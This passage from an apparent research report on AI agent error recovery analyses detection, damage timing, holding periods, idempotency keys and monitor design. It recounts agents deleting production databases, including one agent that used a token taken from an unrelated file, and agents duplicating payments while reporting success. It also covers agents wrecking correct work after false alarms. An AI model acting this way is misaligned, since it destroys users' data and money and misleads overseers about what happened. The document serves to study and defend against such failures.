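| Rahman and colleagues | Successful and failed | The first mistake | The task succeeds | 30.5% of runs with a first mistake |
| Duan and colleagues | Successful and failed | Every local error | The error is gone | 52% of errors |
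| Qi and colleagues | Failed only | Local errors, without the critical one | A later step corrects the error | 62% of errors |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed only | The earliest error that led to failure | The wrong state is gone | None of 95 |
| Mittal | Successful and failed | Wrong steps in synthetic tasks | Later steps are correct again | Rarely |

Much of the disagreement about how often agents repair errors comes from which errors each study followed. Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs, supplied 88 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied and 20 of the 50 that Qi and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues found no repairs because they followed the error that caused each run to fail, which by definition was not repaired in time. Qi and colleagues excluded that critical error from each run and found that agents repaired 62% of the rest. Including the 50 critical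 errors lowers the rate to 54%, close to the 52% in ReInBench.

The measured success rate is also higher per error than per run. Runs with errors in ReInBench contained about two each. If an agent resolves each error independently with a probability of 52%, it resolves both only 27% of the time. A repair rate of one half per error is therefore compatible with a recovery rate of 27 to 30% per run.

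The task also affects recovery rates. Rahman and colleagues applied the same definitions throughout and still found rates of 72% and 19%. In Mittal's balance-tracking task, a wrong balance feeds into every later one and nothing contradicts it, so one would expect errors to be absorbing. When an agent enters a city in the wrong field of a web form, the mistake appears on the next screen.

The model's self-recovery rate and fix windows should therefore come from the same kind of error on the same kind of task. Combining the two-step recoveries in ReInBench with the one-step windows in the coding runs would compare recoveries from typing slips with fix windows for mistakes that had already ruined a task.

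### Results on newer models

Most of these measurements describe older models. The command-line study tested three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four with open weights (Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Each combination of model and scaffold solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82% of a later version of the benchmark, in runs that Rahman and colleagues used to test their verifier. Rahman and colleagues' coding and terminal runs came from models of much the same generation as those Zhao and colleagues used. Mittal's models were older still and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

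Better models fail less often, but we can't infer the length of their fix windows from that alone. If these models repair the easy errors themselves, the errors that still end in failure may be the hardest to see or the quickest to lock in.

ReInBench allows a comparison between generations on the same desktop tasks. The last column divides the unresolved errors by the number of runs.

| Model | Errors per run | Resolved by the agent | Unresolved errors per run |
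|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |

The newer Claude model made errors about half as often as the older one, and the share of errors resolved was 20 percentage points higher. Together these changes cut unresolved errors by two thirds. The median recovery took two steps for every model, so the newer models did not recover noticeably faster.

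In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested 12 models, up to GPT-6.1 Sol, on recovering from other agents' errors. They saved the state of the environment right after each of 129 errors and had the models continue from there, though only the ten open-weight models attempted all 129. The best model completed 16% of the recoveries unaided. When models were given a description of the error and advice on repairing it, the best result was 27%.

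These rates are low partly because the standard is strict. The model had to correct the error, leave other data intact and finish the task, and where there was a user to talk to, it usually had to admit the error as well. The rates are also low because some of the errors could not be corrected. Before the test, Dokme and colleagues had found a working correction for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that none existed for 15. For the other 57, it was unknown whether one existed. So at least 12% of these errors had a B of zero, and at least 44% could still be corrected immediately afterwards. This evidence does not depend on what any particular agent managed to do, whereas a lock-in date set in hindsight does. In the runs where the researchers could establish exactly when correction became impossible, it became impossible at the wrong action itself.

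The experiment also separates detection from repair. In one group of tasks, telling the models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, changed almost nothing, but advice on how to repair the error raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts. In another group, 40 of 84 successful runs left the error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. Studies that define recovery as task success would count all 40 as recoveries.

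## Improving the odds in an agent system

The earlier formula for a constant damage rate and a fixed response delay shows how much each design change can gain:

effective coverage = c × μ / (μ + β) × e^(−βR)

If a system has c = 0.9, μ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 per step, and a response takes five steps, it saves 36% of its errors. The table shows the effect of making one change at a time.

| Change | Term in the model | Effective coverage |
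|---|---|---|
| None | | 36% |
| The detector can find every error | c = 1 | 40% |
| Detection is twice as fast | μ = 0.4 | 44% |
| The agent stops one step after an alarm | R = 1 | 54% |
| Damage is half as fast | β = 0.05 | 56% |
| No damage is possible for the first ten steps | β = 0 until step 10 | 79% |

The ranking depends on the starting values, but for this system a slower path to damage is worth more than a better detector.

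### What each change does

**A check before an irreversible action** removes the competition between detection and damage for that action. The command waits until the check is over, so β and R no longer matter, and effective coverage for that action is the share of wrong commands that the check recognises. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested software around the agent that rejected any action without valid authority before sending it. The software blocked every injected unauthorized action, and in one configuration it did not reduce throughput. A program can easily verify authority, but judging whether an authorized deletion is a mistake is much harder.

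**Checks after each step** raise the detection hazard early on, when most errors are still reversible. They can't reach errors that lock in immediately.

**Staged changes, delayed deletion and undo** lengthen the time to damage. Staging holds the agent's changes in a list until somebody approves them. Delayed deletion hides data but keeps it on disk for a set period. An undo function has to remove the cause as well as the effect. Wang and colleagues found that in 56 of their 95 failed runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

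**Automatic stopping** shortens the response. The stop also has to cover actions that are already in a queue, such as a scheduled email.

### Slower damage, faster detection and holding periods

With an instant response, halving the damage rate helps as much as doubling the detection rate, because only the ratio of the two matters. In the table above, halving the damage rate gives 56% and doubling the detection rate gives 44%, because the response takes five steps and slower damage leaves more time for it. Slower damage also gives the agent more time to resolve the error by itself. In the earlier example with self-recovery, doubling the detection rate raises the share of errors saved from 80% to 86%, while halving the damage rate raises it to 89%.

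A holding period works differently, because it rules out damage completely for a time H after the error. If damage then starts at the constant rate β and the response is instant,

effective coverage = 1 − β / (μ + β) × e^(−μH)

Without the holding period, a fraction β/(μ + β) of errors would cause damage before the detector found them. The factor e^(−μH) is the share of errors the detector hasn't found when the period ends. The next table uses β = 0.1 and a holding period of ten steps.

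| Detection rate per step | Coverage without the period | Coverage with it | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17% | 32% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 82% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 99.9% | 99% |

A holding period prevents a larger share of losses when detection is quick. In percentage points, the gain is largest in the middle row, because few losses remain to be prevented when detection is fastest. If nobody looks at the agent's work during the holding period, the delay only postpones the damage.

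A response that takes R steps uses up part of the period, so H − R replaces H in the formula. For the system at the start of this section, a ten-step period leaves only five steps for detection. The period doesn't help with errors that the detector can never find, so the result must also be multiplied by c.

### Two deleted databases

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. According to Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder's account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command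 to the hosting company, Railway. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by April 27.

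Before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days before the incident. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only website deletions. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to commands sent by programs.

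Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so that window would have left more than 47 hours to undo it. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Crane had created the token used here to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

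A monitor that read the log after each command would have had at most nine seconds to act, counted from the deletion. But the agent had decided to delete the volume before it searched for a token, so the time available from that error was longer, though nobody has reported by how much. A monitor that noticed the agent taking credentials from an unrelated file might have stopped it.

In July 2026, an agent detected its own error quickly, but too late to prevent the damage. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. This command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, and the agent had given it the live one, so all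 22 tables were reset. Within a few minutes, the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done.

| | PocketOS | Personal website |
|---|---|---|
| Time to damage | 9 seconds for the deletion | Almost immediate once the command ran |
| Detection | Within 10 minutes, by the founder | Within minutes, by the agent |
| Recovery | Three days, by the hosting company | Partial, from backups and other sources |
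| Change that would have helped most | Delayed deletion | A separate test database |

A delay on deleting volumes would probably not have saved the website, because the command emptied tables inside the database but left the database itself in place. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" could also have missed the command, because its name suggests a comparison. Read-only access to the live database, which Antipov recommends as the default, would have stopped the command regardless of its name.

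### Repeated payments and messages

An agent can also do damage by repairing an error that doesn't exist. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the payment went through but the agent assumes it didn't and sends it again, the customer pays twice.

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can detect a repeat. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without acting again. In the design from *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the service stores each key for 24 hours by default.

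In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in LIMBO, a set of simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. The services failed in controlled ways, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. When a request had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

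Li proves with two cases that more careful checking can't solve this problem. The original request never arrives in the first case and arrives late in the second. The agent sees exactly the same thing in both until the late request takes effect. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must at some point send the request again. If the delay is long enough, it will also resend the request in the second case and create a duplicate.

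Waiting before the retry is a holding period, and it works if it is longer than the delay before a late request takes effect. When that delay was always 90 seconds, a 60-second wait led to exactly one execution in 43% of runs, and a 120-second wait did so in 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait led to exactly one execution in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every request, 94% of runs had exactly one execution, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

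Letting agents attach a key to every write (any request that changes something) cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without any extra software. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent made up a new one for the retry. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action. This would also help with the problem that a model writes each retry from scratch.

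In the competing-risks model, a working key reduces the damage hazard of a repeated request to zero, whether or not anyone detects the mistake. This is valuable because agents seldom detect it. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

A key works only if the service recognises it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested agents on 12 business tasks in which the confirmation of a successful action was lost. Agents that retried without keys duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised them. Those three had no duplicates, and three others avoided them for reasons such as a database rule against repeated entries. The other six tasks produced all the remaining duplicates. The two models tested were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger agents may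 retry less blindly, though they still could not make a service recognise keys.

With keys alone, the agent also can't tell whether its first request succeeded. The system in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* therefore records each intended action before sending it and, after a failure, queries the service to find out what happened. When the researchers removed that query, the system still suppressed duplicates but left uncertain outcomes unresolved.

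### When to intervene and when to wait

Intervening has drawbacks and may be unnecessary, since agents resolve many errors without help. Duan and colleagues used the desktop tasks in ReInBench to build ReCoF, a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover by itself. It combines a language model's judgement with patterns learned from earlier recoveries, and its input is the task and up to five recent steps.

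The table shows its results on 238 errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible outcomes, and F1 penalises both missed cases and false predictions. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model that made the errors | Macro-F1 | Share of lasting errors recognised | How often a prediction of recovery is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 75% | 79% |
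| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 64% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 59% | 81% |

Whether 80% is good enough depends on the costs. Let K be the cost of an intervention, L the cost of the damage, and p the probability that the agent resolves the error before damage occurs. If an intervention always works, leaving the error alone is better when

(1 − p) × L < K

Without a prediction, p is about 60% for these errors, so waiting is worthwhile only if the damage would cost less than 2.5 times as much as an intervention. When ReCoF predicts recovery, p rises to about 80% and the limit rises to five times. The damage from a typing mistake in a draft may well fall below that limit, but the damage from an error just before a payment probably doesn't. Both limits assume that every error the agent doesn't resolve ends in damage.

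The choice doesn't have to be final. Suppose that in the next step the agent resolves the error with probability s, and damage occurs with probability b. Waiting one more step saves K in the first case and costs an extra L − K in the second, so it pays when

s × K > b × (L − K)

On the desktop tasks, agents resolved roughly 15% of open errors at each of the first two steps. If the damage hazard is 5% per step, waiting is worthwhile when the damage would be up to four times as bad as intervening. If the hazard is 1%, the limit is 16 times. Recoveries become much rarer after those two steps, so waiting longer makes sense only if the damage hazard has fallen too.

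A system can avoid much of this trade-off by letting the agent continue but holding back its irreversible actions. The damage hazard is then close to zero, and the main downside of waiting is the extra steps.

Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any runs, so it is unknown whether acting on ReCoF's predictions would improve results. They also gave ReCoF the step at which each error occurred. A real monitor would first have to find the error, and by then the agent may have resolved it or done the damage.

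### How a false alarm can start the damage

So far, the loss from an unnecessary intervention has been only K. It can be much larger if the agent believes the alarm and changes something that was right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In every run they scored, the work was correct before somebody falsely blamed it for a later problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent could not get the facts that would settle whether it was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

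In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The agent finds that it has no replacement and recognises that removing the current certificate would disable secure connections, but removes it anyway. To measure the harm, Mao and colleagues replayed 60 connections to the site, all of which fail without the approved certificate.

In a test of 14 recent models, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it. Agents damaged work they had just finished more often than work they inherited with saved evidence.

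In the competing-risks model, the error begins when the agent accepts the false alarm, and the times to detection and to damage both start then. The time to damage can be very short because accepting the alarm prompts the agent to change something. The monitor may not flag that change, since it raised the alarm.

False alarms can cancel out a monitor's benefit if they lead the agent to damage correct work. Suppose an agent makes three errors per 100 steps, and a monitor raises effective coverage from 50% to 70%, preventing 0.6 losses per 100 steps. If the monitor also raises two false alarms per 100 steps, and the agent damages correct work after 30% of them, the false alarms cause 0.6 losses, as many as the monitor prevents. Wrongly stopping good runs is a separate harm.

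The 60% comes from tasks designed so that the agent could not disprove the accusation, and many of them added pressure such as urgency or a manager's authority, so it is not an estimate for ordinary alarms. A monitor that points to a specific line in a log gives the agent something to check. The wording of an alarm still matters, because a vague accusation carries this risk and may do little good. In some of the tests by Dokme and colleagues, merely telling a model about a real error hardly helped.

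A safer alarm pauses the agent, shows the evidence and requests a check before any change. A mistaken pause is much easier to undo than a mistaken repair. Any repair should pass the same pre-action checks as other commands. Mao and colleagues found that a gate in the software around the agent that responded to warning signs during the run reduced the harm by 74%.

### Dividing a fixed number of checks

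Checking takes money or a reviewer's time, so most systems can't check everything. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the amount of checking on the stakes, how reversible the actions are, and how much freedom the agent has. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages.

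A hypothetical run has 100 steps, ten of them irreversible. Each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. A wrong irreversible action causes 50 units of damage, and only a check beforehand can prevent the damage. A wrong reversible action causes 5 units of damage if it passes its point of no return, which happens at a rate of 0.05 per step. Regular reviews can catch it before then, and one review covers all the work still open. Every check takes the same effort and detects every error it covers.

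Without checks, the expected loss is 10 units from irreversible actions and 9 from reversible ones. The formula for regular reviews gives these results.

| Total checks | Before irreversible actions | Reviews of reversible work | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.9 |

With 20 checks, the best plan covers all ten irreversible actions and uses the rest for reviews. Dividing the checks in proportion to the number of steps, as in the fifth row, leads to almost five times the loss.

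With only ten checks, the best split is three reviews and seven checks on irreversible actions. Each check on an irreversible action saves 1 unit. The first three reviews save 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1 units because each covers many steps, but a fourth would save only 0.8.

If the ten irreversible actions can be staged, meaning held until the end of the run, one check can cover them all. With ten checks, staging lowers the expected loss from 7.6 to 2.1, or to 3.3 if the joint check takes as much effort as five ordinary ones. Staging therefore helps most when checks are scarce, provided that the agent can finish its other work without the results of the staged actions.

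A clean test run is a poor reason to stop checking an irreversible action. In Khurdi's development tests, on tasks where a model sometimes caused damage, a single run did not reveal the problem 80% of the time on average. The most capable model tested caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, but it did so in 5 of 32 runs of that task.

### Finding where the time goes

A team can use records of past losses to choose which change to try. For each error that ended in damage, it can set the response time to zero and check whether detection would have come before the point of no return. It can then restore the response time and set the detection time to zero. If instant response would have prevented the damage in 2 of 20 cases and instant detection in 11, the system loses most of its time in detection. Some errors may need both improvements, so the team should also try setting both times to zero.

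| What the records show | Where the system loses time | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains evidence of the error many steps before the alarm | Detection | Checks after each step |
| The alarm comes in time, but the agent continues or waits for a reviewer | Response | Automatic stopping |
| The agent repeatedly makes new plans based on the same false belief | Response | Specific advice on the repair, or a restart without the belief |
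| The damage happens in the same step as the error | Neither | A check before the action, or a holding period |
| The monitor misses the error even in the complete log | Neither | Better information, such as the task's requirements |

In a log that recorded only detection and recovery, the PocketOS deletion would look like a slow response, because Crane noticed it within ten minutes and recovery took three days. Adding the time to damage, which was nine seconds, would show that even an instant response to Crane's alert would have been too late to prevent the deletion.
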